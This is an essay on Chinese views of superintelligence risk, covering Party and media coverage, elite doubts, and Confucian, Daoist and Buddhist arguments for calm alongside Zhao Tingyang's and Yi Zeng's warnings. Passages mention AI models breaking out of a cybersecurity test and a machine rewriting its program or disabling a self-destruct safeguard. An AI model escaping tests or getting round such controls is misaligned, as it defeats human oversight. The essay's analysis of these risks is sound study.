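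It is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a list of dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to the export controls of "certain countries". The essay's proposals include safety red lines and human control at all times, but also room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan proposes that cooperation begin with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, because the great powers do not yet trust one another enough for more.

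Translators also disagree about one term in the essay, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers take loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading, Qing Yuan may have meant rapid progress in general rather than a machine that keeps redesigning itself. The essay's words about human survival are not ambiguous in this way.

The essay gives no office or title for Qing Yuan and announces no new policy. But the editors evidently meant to print the sentence, because on 27 November the journal's website, 求是网, republished the essay's discussion of dangers as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which kept the warning and left out the remedies. The Party press had already covered the subject in January, when *People's Daily* printed Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"),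 a conversation between one of its commentators and the scientist Yi Zeng.

### Western warnings in Chinese media

Educated readers in China also find these ideas outside Party journals. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) analysed 61 mainland media pieces about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each received more than twenty articles. "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner received thirteen, some of them a year late, when his hedge fund's returns made news. "Superintelligence Strategy", on how states might deter one another from building superintelligence, received six.

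Duff classed 85% of the pieces as neutral, meaning the writers took no position on what they summarised. He estimates over a million readers for Amodei's essay and "AI 2027", and hundreds of thousands for the other two. Discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew nearly 280,000 views. One user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to have dinner while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

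Many writers left out the parts about China. Rivalry between China and the United States is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the pieces mentioned it, and only 18% of those on Amodei's essay did. The financial news provider Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of his essay without the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, and a headhunting firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff thinks individual editors made these cuts without instructions from the state, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some writers did discuss the rivalry. The warnings about machines escaping control stayed in, so editors evidently considered extinction a safer subject than criticism of the Party.

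Duff's study shows that Chinese editors pass on these warnings without ridicule and that a sizeable audience reads them, though even a million readers would be less than 0.1 per cent of China's population. The study cannot show how many readers agree. Editors might publish a neutral summary out of alarm, curiosity or a wish for clicks. Because Duff looked for coverage of particular essays, he could not measure how often editors ignored the subject.

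The coverage continued in September 2026, when the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) retold an essay by Jakub Pachocki at length in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"). Guancha compared AI engineers to gardeners who feed a plant without knowing how it grows. It said that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor AI systems and align them with human aims, and that people might be losing control of AI.

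### Elites with other worries

Many influential people in China are sceptical of AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Fu collected their complaints in 2025. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned provinces against a "blind rush" into AI that would leave them with unused capacity and bad debts. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, said that enthusiasts generalised from isolated successes. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, called the field exciting on the surface and chaotic underneath. Xi asked officials whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

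The economic objection persisted in 2026, when the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that heavy spending on AI had produced few gains outside the technology industry. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang also held that today's models can do only explicit and highly repetitive work. That second claim is out of date, because a month earlier Guancha's article had described systems that overturn mathematical conjectures.

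People can worry about both waste and extinction, but doubts about what AI can do weaken the case for fearing it. Someone who believes that large models are overhyped can stay calm about superintelligence without drawing on Daoism. Many of Corvino and Li's students doubt that AI will surpass people, and some senior figures evidently do too. There is little evidence about experts in general. Fu cites a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in March 2023, as showing that most experts viewed the development of large language models negatively, but adds that it predates the first Chinese chatbot and that some of the experts may have changed their minds.

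The science writer Fang Shimin distinguishes the fear of superintelligence from the fear of an AI disaster, which other writers often conflate. Fang (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great are the dangers of AI really?"), says that people who expect superintelligence to exterminate humanity have read too much science fiction, since present AI has no real intelligence. But Fang also thinks that out-of-control AI could cause a major disaster, and that this is becoming more likely as companies build models that can rewrite themselves. Fang would therefore appear calm in a poll that asked only about superintelligence.

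Some company leaders talk about self-improving AI with enthusiasm. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. The company's new ambition resembles the process that Gao's paper predicted would lead to catastrophe.

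### Is the alarm imported?

A defender of cultural explanations can reply that these elites are repeating a foreign debate, and much of the evidence supports this. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004. Yu's August 2026 column on a financial website, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"), took its definition of existential risk from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its forecasts from "Situational Awareness" (余, 2026). Zhong Yan's commentary explains loss of control using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip-making machine, Hinton's estimate of the odds, Elon Musk and *The Terminator*. Singer and colleagues themselves present CnAISDA as an example of how ideas about AI safety spread from abroad into a different political system.

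However, this reply weakens the cultural explanation. If Chinese scientists and Party writers became worried after reading foreign arguments, or after learning that a model had broken out of a test, their inherited ideas did not keep them calm. They may have been calm earlier because they had not met the arguments or had not yet seen evidence for them. Lack of information would then explain their calm, as it would for people in any other country who had never heard of superintelligence.

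"Western-trained" also describes Yao much better than it describes officials such as Xi and Ding, who made their careers inside the Party. And an idea's foreign origin is not evidence that the person repeating it is insincere. Xi opened the July speech with the 1956 workshop in New Hampshire where young scholars proposed the concept of AI, and that origin is no reason to doubt that Chinese engineers believe in AI.

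A more modest version of the reply is still defensible. Perhaps Chinese traditions gave people little reason to develop this fear on their own, so it had to come from abroad and has not spread far beyond people who follow foreign debates. Duff's readership figures are consistent with that. But most Americans also learned of the fear of superintelligence from a small number of researchers, writers and film-makers. To show that culture matters even after people have heard the arguments, one would have to find that Chinese engineers are calmer than American engineers who know the same arguments and expect the same progress in AI.

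### Belief or diplomacy?

In September 2026 China's foreign ministry appeared to reject the whole subject of AI catastrophe. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had called for slower AI development in an essay that also said a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The ministry called this fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Its spokesperson added that such talk would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

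As with the survey respondents who opposed a pause, this does not prove that the officials thought AI was safe, particularly since Amodei also wanted to deny China chips. The reaction outside government was milder. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) found that technology and policy circles in China were sceptical of the idea but did not reject it, much like their American counterparts.

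Diplomacy can also encourage officials to sound more worried than they are. China's leaders feared being shut out of international rule-making, which gave them reason to sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI whatever they thought of those risks. The *Qiushi* essay is about global governance and appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting gives little detail.

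Knowing who each statement was meant for helps somewhat in separating the two motives. The speeches at Davos and the United Nations were for foreigners. The 2024 plan sets tasks for China's own officials, Xi made his remark about a double-edged sword to Chinese scientists, and *Qiushi* is aimed at Party members. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have had little reason to raise the danger with these domestic audiences. The domestic texts are therefore better evidence of belief, although most of them don't clearly separate loss of control from cyberattacks, unemployment or threats to the Party.

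Actions would be even better evidence, but so far there are few. In DigiChina's collection, Lu Xiaomeng of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes that China imposes only modest requirements on the large models on which companies build their products. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects stricter rules and more testing before release. If Beijing gave up money and prestige to withhold a powerful Chinese model that had failed a test for loss of control, that would be much stronger evidence of belief than speeches are.

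Lu attributes the change of tone to the progress of Chinese AI rather than to culture. She argues that officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged, and that they talk about safety more now that those models are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether their motive is strategic or opportunistic.

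## How are Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas supposed to reduce fear of AI?

People who fear superintelligence often picture it as a usurper that replaces humanity or a slave that turns on its master. Several philosophers and writers argue that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions offer less frightening pictures, in which AI might be a companion, an immortal, or one more change in a constantly changing world. These arguments may well explain why some scholars are calm. They remain unproven as explanations of how the Chinese public feels, because the people making them infer present-day opinion from old texts without showing that the texts shape it.

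### Humans were never at the top

Song, who directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, gives three reasons for what Song calls "much less panic in China than in the West". The best known concerns the place of human beings. With its unstated premises filled in, it runs:

1. A machine more capable than people is most alarming to those who believe that humans hold, and should hold, the highest place in the world.
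2. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not give humans that place.
3. These traditions still shape how people in China think.
4. Therefore people in China find such a machine less alarming.

Song cites texts to support the claim about the traditions. The *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual that both Confucians and Daoists drew on, gave rise to the idea of a trinity of heaven, earth and humanity, in which people flourish only if they follow the laws of nature. Laozi wrote that humans take their law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the *dao*. Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal and share the Buddha's nature. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so an AI could be just another kind of super-being.

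This explains well why AI might not wound people's pride, since those who never thought humans supreme have no supremacy to lose. But mass death and permanent helplessness are bad for creatures of any rank. A villager who regards the tiger as a fellow being with an equal right to the forest still has reason to bar the door at night. To explain calm about extinction, Song would also have to show that people who don't place humanity at the top would mind its disappearance less.

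Song also concedes that the human-centred outlook "is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China", which weakens the claim that the traditions still shape people's thinking. If so, Chinese engineers and office workers may see humanity's place in the world much as Americans do. Song adds that many Chinese philosophers don't expect machines to exceed human intelligence, which would be reason enough for calm.

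The traditions do not always lead to calm. Song reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten family ties. Many philosophers also infer from the unity of humans and nature that people should guide AI and sometimes suppress it.

### Change and self-cultivation

Song's argument from change has a similar form:

1. People fear a machine age partly because they expect the present order to last.
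2. In the *Book of Changes*, constant change is the basic condition of the world. Daoists advise people to adapt to circumstances, and Buddhists hold that everything is impermanent.
3. People who grow up among these ideas expect upheaval and look for ways to live with it.
4. Therefore AI alarms them less.

Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the I Ching, as saying that "there is no situation without a way out." But extinction has no way out, because people can adapt to a new job or a new kind of neighbour only if they are alive. The argument suits ordinary upheavals, such as unemployment, better than catastrophe. Yet if an inherited acceptance of change calmed people about AI, it should also have calmed the taxi drivers in Wuhan who objected to losing work to robotaxis.

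The remaining argument concerns self-cultivation, the lifelong effort to improve one's own character:

1. All three traditions hold that a good society begins with individuals who examine and restrain themselves.
2. The AI that people build will be only as moral as they are.
3. Therefore people should respond to the risks of AI by reforming themselves.

This argument moves the worry from the machine to its makers but does not reduce it. Song writes that "we may be the crux of the problem". Someone who agreed and also thought that ruthless competitors ran the AI companies would have more reason for alarm. Song also asks people everywhere, not only in China, to give up zero-sum competition and the pursuit of maximum wealth.

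### A creator who expects revolt

Yao Zhongqiu, who directs a centre for historical political science at Renmin University of China, tries to explain why people in the West are afraid. In Yan's summary, the argument is roughly this:

1. In the Jewish and Christian creation story, God makes human beings and rules them as a master rules servants.
2. A master has reason to expect servants to rebel.
3. People who grow up with this story apply it to whatever they create themselves.
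4. Therefore they expect a conscious AI to turn on them.
5. Chinese tradition has no such God, so it does not teach people to expect revolt from what they make.

Yan contrasts the creator God with *ziran* (自然), which is usually translated as "nature" but is closer to "self-so". It describes a world that generates itself, in which making things is a way of taking part. The gods of Yan's childhood were more like helpful giants. Shennong nearly died several times while tasting herbs to find out which were safe, and Nüwa mended a hole in the sky with coloured stone. China does have a story about the creation of people, and Nicholas Bequelin's *Shooting the Suns*, in The Ideas Letter, describes a mural of Nüwa creating humanity in a Beijing subway station. But Yao's argument depends on a creator who rules, and Yan's giants don't keep people as servants.

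Anna Greenspan makes a related case in an extract published with Wang Xin's *Machine Envy*. In 1964 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the science of communication and control, compared its machines to dangerous magic. Greenspan traces this worry to the Abrahamic religions, which link knowledge to disobedience in the story of Adam and Eve. But in Wiener's own examples, the magic causes harm by obeying. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom keeps fetching water as ordered until the house floods. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a family wishes for money and receives an insurance payment for their son's death.

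Much of the present case for AI catastrophe concerns an AI that does harm through obedience or indifference rather than resentment. The exam candidate and the paperclip-making machine in Zhong Yan's commentary hate nobody, and a reader who has never heard of Adam and Eve can follow the commentary's reasoning. Yao may have explained why some people imagine a resentful AI, but that explanation does not address the fear of an obedient or indifferent one.

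Yao's account is also hard to test. Yao traces the fear to assumptions that, as Yan puts it, "don't easily surface in people's self-awareness", so asking people about their fears would neither confirm nor refute it. Researchers could compare Americans who had a religious upbringing with those who did not, but if the two groups were equally afraid, Yao could reply that the second group had absorbed the creation story from the culture around them.

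Yao suggests that it might be better for AI to become conscious, because people could then guide it towards a mature sense of self and cultivate its morals, as they do with one another. This hope depends on AI responding to guidance as a child does. Yao also suspects that self-awareness requires *qing* (情), emotions that develop through living in a body among other people, which an AI would somehow have to acquire.

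### Approachable immortals

Gai Fei, a philosopher at Yunnan University who studies Daoist beliefs about celestial beings, spoke at an August 2020 workshop whose proceedings appear in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*. Gai's argument can be set out as follows:

1. People imagine superhuman AI on the model of the superhuman beings they already know.
2. In Western traditions gods stand far above people, and ghosts and demons are usually hostile and refuse to communicate.
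3. In Chinese traditions immortals and spirits mix with people, are often benign, and may bless those who treat them well. Humans can even become immortals themselves.
4. Therefore people in China are readier to expect a superhuman AI to live alongside them, and perhaps to help them become superhuman.

People have long hoped to become superhuman. In a book excerpt on Big Think (2025), Gai points to Daoist alchemists who swallowed crystals and metals to try to acquire a metallic body. The workshop report compares the Daoist idea with Elon Musk's proposal to link human brains to computers. But Musk proposed this to make domination by AI less likely, so people can want to merge with machines out of fear as well as trust.

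The contrast between the two sets of spirits is also too sharp. Catholics ask saints, who were once human, for help with everyday problems such as lost keys, and Chinese folklore has many malicious ghosts. Gai claims only that Chinese spirits are *often* benign, which is fair, but someone who knows of both kind and cruel spirits has no special reason to group AI with the kind ones.

The workshop report acknowledges that, after 150 years of imported ideas, Chinese attitudes to AI often resemble the Western picture of master and slave. This damages both Gai's argument and Yao's because, if true, neither friendly immortals nor the lack of a creator God decides how most people in China now think about machines. The organisers believe that older ideas persist beneath the imported ones, but their evidence is historical, and they left public perceptions of AI for a later meeting. One of their speakers,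 the historian Zhang Baichun, also described ancient thinkers as apprehensive about new machines.

### A place in the Confucian order

Li Chenyang, an authority on the Confucian idea of harmony, starts from "graded love". Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, taught that a noble person is affectionate towards family, humane towards people in general, and caring towards things. Li extends this to AI:

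1. In Confucian ethics, what people owe another being depends on their relationship with it and on its moral development.
2. There is therefore room for beings that are neither equals nor mere tools.
3. AI can enter this order among the "things" (*wu*, 物) that people should value, and can rise as it learns to make moral decisions.
4. Therefore people don't have to choose between enslaving AI and submitting to it.

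Li's proposal covers both how to treat AI and how to design it. Mencius thought that people are born with a kind heart, while his later rival Xunzi thought that they become good only through strict rules. According to Di Toro's *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (2026), Li wants AI to have both the heart and the rules. Engineers would have to build that kindness into the machine, so the proposal is reassuring only if they succeed. Di Toro doubts that they can, because the Chinese word for heart, *xin* (心), covers bodily feeling as well as thought, and a machine may have no feelings from which empathy could grow.

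Li also writes that AI means "the end of humanity in an important sense". Li means that people will lose the special status they have claimed for themselves, and thinks they may be better off for learning that they never had it. An AI safety researcher would take the phrase as a prediction of extinction, but Li's calm about losing this status is little evidence of how Li would feel about everyone's death.

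Other Confucian proposals deal more with everyday life. The philosopher Liu Jeeloo wants a rule that robots must help people who are trying to improve morally. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) argues that Confucians will welcome self-driving cars that leave families free to talk, but will worry about old people growing attached to robot carers, which designers might prevent by making the robots ugly. Bell accepts AI teachers only where human ones are unavailable. These are recommendations, as Bell's title makes clear, and they do not address AI catastrophe.

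### What harmony means

Harmony (*he*, 和) in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, can include disagreement, though these discussions often treat it as getting along. The noble person harmonises with others without being the same as them, while the petty person does the reverse. A minister who praises every plan the ruler proposes is merely being the same, whereas one who points out a flaw and helps to mend the plan is harmonising, though the conversation may be unpleasant.

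Li describes harmony as a process with five features: different parties, tension between them, coordination, mutual transformation, and renewal. Li contrasts this with the harmony of Pythagoras and Plato, in which things conform to an order fixed in advance. In Li's account, the parties work out the order as they go and have to keep working at it.

If harmony requires both sides to adjust, an AI that people can no longer correct would destroy it, so a believer in harmony could be very worried about AI. The science ministry committee's 2021 norms on human control of AI also called for "human–computer harmony and friendliness". In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng likewise pairs harmony with limits that developers must not cross, but adds that human values should also be able to change.

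Zeng and Sun's survey also suggests this. Many of their respondents expected strong AI to coexist harmoniously with humans but still saw an existential risk, though they may have meant something looser by "harmoniously" than Li does.

### The words for AI

Some writers find a reason for calm in the Chinese language. The term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), begins with the characters for "person" and "work". Shuang Frost, in another of the extracts published with *Machine Envy*, translates the whole as "human-made intelligence", and Bequelin makes the same point. Their argument is:

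1. The English word "artificial" suggests something fake, as in an artificial smile, or something alien to humanity.
2. *Rengong* suggests something that people have made by their own labour.
3. The associations of a name affect how people feel about the thing it names.
4. Therefore Chinese speakers find AI more familiar and less threatening.

Bequelin extends the argument to the term AGI. The Chinese word for "general" in this term is *tongyong* (通用), which Bequelin reads as "something widely spread for use". On this reading, Chinese speakers understand AGI as a product that everyone will have, rather than as the machine that can do anything that Americans imagine.

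Frost's best evidence is an industry joke that AI is all *rengong* (human labour) and no *zhineng* (intelligence). The joke proves that Chinese speakers can hear "human labour" in the word. But puns usually work by reviving a meaning that listeners had stopped noticing, and this one makes fun of AI for being less intelligent than its name suggests.

Japanese provides a better test. Chinese borrowed the term in the mid-twentieth century from the Japanese *jinkō chinō* (人工知能), which has the same two characters for "artificial". If those characters are comforting in China, they should be comforting in Japan too. If people in Japan do not share China's optimism, the name cannot explain the difference.

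A word's origin is a poor guide to the feelings it evokes. "Artificial" comes from Latin words for skill and making and, like *rengong*, once meant roughly "made by human work", yet English speakers still hear "fake" in it. Chinese speakers also use *rengong* much as English speakers use "artificial", including for artificial lakes and artificial respiration.

Frost's own study of another term points to the opposite conclusion. *Heikeji* (黑科技), "black technology", comes from the Japanese novel series *Full Metal Panic!*, where it refers to inventions beyond human understanding that can create or destroy. In China it lost its threatening sense and became a term of praise, even though *hei*, "black", can also mean "illicit" or "evil". If people's feelings depended on the meanings of the characters, *heikeji* would sound sinister. It seems more likely that enthusiasm for technology changed the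 word's meaning.

Chinese writers can also find warnings in the same vocabulary. *中国人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, divides *zhineng*, "intelligence", into *zhi* (智), wisdom, and *neng* (能), ability, and traces many of AI's risks to a mismatch between the two. Bequelin acknowledges that the English terms are widely used in China too. An engineer in Shenzhen who says "AGI" may not be thinking of the Chinese word *tongyong*.

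### Explanation or advice?

Some of these authors describe how people feel about AI, and others recommend how everyone should think about it. Advice can be good even if nobody follows it yet, but it can explain an existing attitude only if people already think that way.

| Author | Describes or recommends | Evidence offered | What an explanation of public calm still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Describes less panic in China; recommends self-cultivation | Classical texts and the views of philosophers | Proof that people who don't put humans first, or who accept change more readily, fear AI less |
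| Yao, in Yan's summary | Describes Western fear; recommends raising a conscious AI well | A contrast between creation stories | Proof that belief in a ruling creator makes people expect revolt from machines |
| Gai, at the Berggruen Institute workshop | Describes how people are likely to see AI | Myths and Daoist beliefs | Proof that people liken AI to immortals |
| Li, as Di Toro reports | Recommends | Mencius, Xunzi and Daoist thought | Proof that people already give AI a place in a graded order |
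| Bell | Recommends | Confucian and Marxist ideals, applied to cases | Proof that people share these ideals and that they bear on catastrophe |
| Frost, and Bequelin in The Ideas Letter | Describe | The parts of words and an industry joke | Proof that speakers notice the parts and feel calmer for it |

Song's essay is the clearest example of a claim about philosophers being extended to the public. The subtitle introduces it as an explanation of why "some Chinese philosophers" are less alarmed than Western ones, and the essay can support that because Song has discussed AI with such people. Later, the essay describes "the Chinese" in general as calm.

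People who have never read the classics may still have learned from proverbs, temple visits or a grandmother's stories that luck changes and that spirits repay kindness. But no author offers a survey linking such beliefs to worry about AI, such as one that asks people both whether they pray to immortals and how much they fear losing control of AI.

### "Culturally prepared" for superintelligence

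Popular accounts make stronger claims than the philosophers do. An article in Asia Times claims that the societies best placed to steer superintelligence will be the most "culturally prepared", and that China's Confucian and Daoist heritage prepares it better than most. The article relies on the American futurist Lawrence Taub, who divided history into ages of spiritual leaders, warriors, merchants and workers, with a new spiritual age to follow. Taub expected East Asia to lead the last part of the workers' age and to perfect the machines that end compulsory work. The article argues that Confucians would then cope well because they have spent two thousand years asking what a human being is for.

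This claim is about finding meaning in a life without work, and it assumes that AI will follow instructions. The article mentions the control problem but restates it as the question of how AI can serve "the long-term flourishing of the whole". A society that agreed on the answer would still need a way to make the AI comply. As evidence of China's readiness, the article cites its lead in 57 of 64 critical technologies, which is evidence of industrial strength rather than of Confucian influence. Even William Kelly, an expert on Taub whom the article quotes, expects East Asia to face the same spiritual void as the West when work ends.

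The excerpt on Big Think warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy "can easily serve national business interests". A government or a robot maker would certainly welcome the idea that Chinese tradition favors AI. That does not make the claims false, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than quotations from Laozi.

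## Do Chinese philosophers and classical texts bear this out?

Chinese philosophers and classical texts only partly support the cultural explanation for calm. One of the most famous stories in the Daoist classics is about a man who refuses to use a machine. Zhao Tingyang and Yi Zeng, two living thinkers, have both written at length about superintelligence, and both think it could end humanity. They use traditional ideas mainly to work out what people should do about the danger. The traditions can support either calm or alarm, so they are a weak explanation for either.

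### The gardener and the well-sweep

The story is in the *Zhuangzi*, one of the founding texts of Daoism. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, is travelling when he sees an old man watering a vegetable garden. The man goes down to the well, fills a jar and carries it back in his arms, working hard but getting very little done. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever weighted at the back, which can water a hundred plots in a day.

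The gardener looks angry, then laughs. He says his teacher taught him that people who have clever machines will have scheming business, and that scheming business produces a scheming mind (*jixin*, 机心). A person with such a mind loses their simplicity and becomes restless, and the *dao* does not stay with the restless. He knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it. Zigong turns pale and walks for miles before he recovers.

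People who retell the story often stop there, but the Chinese Text Project's text of *Heaven and Earth* continues. Zigong tells his students that Confucius taught him to seek great results from little effort, and that he now thinks this was wrong. Confucius, less impressed, replies that the gardener knows the first thing but not what follows from it, and looks after what is inside him but neglects what is outside. Yet Confucius also speaks respectfully of anyone who really could return to simplicity. A reader can therefore side with the gardener or against him.

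The gardener fears what he will become if he uses the lever, not that it will escape his control. A student who worries that letting a chatbot write every essay will make it harder to think has much the same fear, and it concerns an ordinary harm. In *“物物而不物於物”* ("Using things without being used by them"), Lu Jun (2025), a doctoral student at Sichuan University, likewise takes Zhuangzi to have given an early warning about alienation through AI. The story has little bearing on extinction, but it counts against the claim that Daoists have always been at ease with machines. The book excerpt on Big Think objects on these grounds to Song, who explains why China does not fear AI by appealing to schools of thought whose early followers often condemned machines.

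### Thinkers who liked tools

Other Chinese thinkers were friendlier to technology. The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi and rivals of the early Confucians, sided with artisans and argued against the Confucian ideal of handing down old knowledge rather than creating something new. Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Neo-Confucian, recorded advances in physics, mathematics and medicine, and saw no contradiction between technology and Confucius's teachings. Buddhists were among the first people to use printing, and some now use smartphone rituals and robot monks.

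The *Zhuangzi* also has the story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox effortlessly because he has learned to guide his knife through the hollows of its body. Some readers take the story as Daoist approval of technology, and the excerpt compares Ding's ease with machine learning, in which abilities emerge without anyone writing explicit rules for them. But the gardener could admire Ding and still refuse the well-sweep, because Ding uses a hand tool and has practiced for years, while a well-sweep lets a beginner do in a day what the gardener could not do in a month.

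Even the Mohists are hard to classify. Zhang Baichun, the historian at the Berggruen Institute workshop, counted them among the schools that were apprehensive about new technology. A story in the *Mozi* suggests how they could be both apprehensive about technology and open to it. When a carpenter built a wooden bird that flew for three days, Mozi told him that a cart's linchpin was better work because it was useful to people. Someone with that attitude would welcome some machines and dismiss others, and would want to know what an AI was for before judging it.

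### Invention went on regardless

Zhang's main finding was that people went on inventing even though leading thinkers distrusted machines and regarded automatic devices and weapons as supernatural. Zhang pointed to new inventions from the Warring States period (475–221 BC) and from the Han, Tang, Northern Song and Yuan dynasties. Song, who was also at the workshop, summed up that ancient China's philosophies did not seem to have inhibited its technologies.

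That conclusion raises a problem for Song's own essay. If scholars distrusted machines for centuries and craftsmen built them anyway, it is unclear why the friendlier ideas of other scholars would decide how office workers feel about AI today.

However, Zhang's evidence does not prove that philosophy had no effect. China might have had more inventors without Confucius and Zhuangzi, and nobody can test this. Zhang's examples also show what people built rather than how they felt about it, which is what the polls measure. A farmer could install a well-sweep because the neighbours had one and still feel uneasy about it, just as many people today use AI at work while worrying about their jobs.

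Zhang attributes the old distrust to uncertainty. People who do not understand how a technology works have to imagine what it will do, and they are unsure who will use it and for what purpose. A knife, in Zhang's example, can chop meat or kill a person. This explanation does not depend on Chinese thought, and it would apply equally to the Europeans who, according to the excerpt on Big Think, called early photography blasphemous. It also suggests that attitudes to AI in China will depend heavily on what people learn about it, and what they learn could change within months.

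### Zhao Tingyang's elegy for humanity

Zhao Tingyang's writing on AI is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese philosophy makes people calm about superintelligence. The title of his 2022 book, *人工智能的神话或悲歌*, means "The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence". Zhou explains in a review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, that the myth is the appearance of a machine with a mind of its own, and the elegy is for the human beings it replaces.

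Zhao does not think existing AI poses this danger, because a system that only follows its program cannot reflect on itself and so cannot decide that its rules ought to be different. The danger would begin with a machine that had self-consciousness and free will. Such a machine could examine its own program and rewrite it to suit its needs, and could do the same with the norms of society. Zhao adds that it might invent a language as general as human language, which it could use to reinterpret and redefine every other program, presumably including any that people had written to restrain it. Humans would no longer be the only beings who decide the rules. They might not survive the change, and human history as we know it could end.

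An earlier essay by Zhao sets out three conditions for safety, which Ding lists in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*:

- Energy has to be practically unlimited, so that humans and superintelligence do not compete for it.
- Every such system needs a self-destruct device that goes off if the system tries to modify its own program.
- The world needs a new kind of politics, which Zhao calls *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven". This is an ancient Chinese term that Zhao uses for a world order that excludes nobody and has the authority to stop high-risk behaviour anywhere.

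None of these conditions would be easy to meet, and the first two might not be enough. A superintelligence with plenty of energy could still compete with people for land, water or metals. The self-destruct device works only if the machine can't disable it first, which would be hard to ensure with a machine clever enough to redesign itself. The political condition makes sense even to someone who doubts the technical ones, because no single country can stop its rivals from building a dangerous system.

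Zhao may also be wrong to emphasize self-consciousness so much. The OpenAI models that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 did not have to be conscious to do it, and an AI could rewrite its own program without being aware of anything. Someone who accepted Zhao's argument might therefore worry too little about a machine that showed no sign of consciousness.

Zhao already considers AI a serious danger and proposes *tianxia* as a remedy, rather than finding reassurance in it. Zhao is not the only Chinese philosopher to take the danger seriously. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Rethinking the continuity of AI"), an article in *Social Sciences in China*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) of Fudan University rejects the idea that AI progresses smoothly from today's tools to superintelligence. Yang expects a series of ruptures, in which AI becomes an agent, then a subject that has knowledge, and finally a new kind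 of being that puts human existence in question. Yang describes this last step partly as an "upgrade of existence", a phrase that also appears in a chapter title in the English edition of Zhao's book, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027).

### Yi Zeng on harmony and extinction

Yi Zeng is the clearest example of someone who both believes in harmony with AI and fears extinction. Zeng was lead author of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which call for "Harmony and Cooperation" and a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Zeng also contributed to the 2019 national principles, in which the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence put "Harmony and Human-friendly" first. In the slides of *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng traces symbiosis to Confucian harmony and offers future AI three models of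 character: the exemplary person of Confucianism, the pure-souled person of Daoism and the Buddha.

In the same slides, Zeng associates the view of AI as a competitor or enemy with most Western countries. Zeng therefore accepts part of the cultural contrast that Song and others draw, but is still worried.

In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (June 2023), Zeng defended both the open letter calling for a pause and a one-sentence international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Zeng wrote that superintelligence might see humans as ants and compete with them for resources, but considered present-day AI the more urgent threat. A system that does not know what life and death are could take a fatal step without recognising it as one, and people might not notice in time. It could also worsen existing hatreds and misunderstandings between people.

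Zeng repeated this warning to the UN Security Council the following month in a speech titled *AI for the good of international peace and security*. Zeng (2023) said that "we haven’t given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", that giving it such reasons might take decades, and suggested that people might first have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

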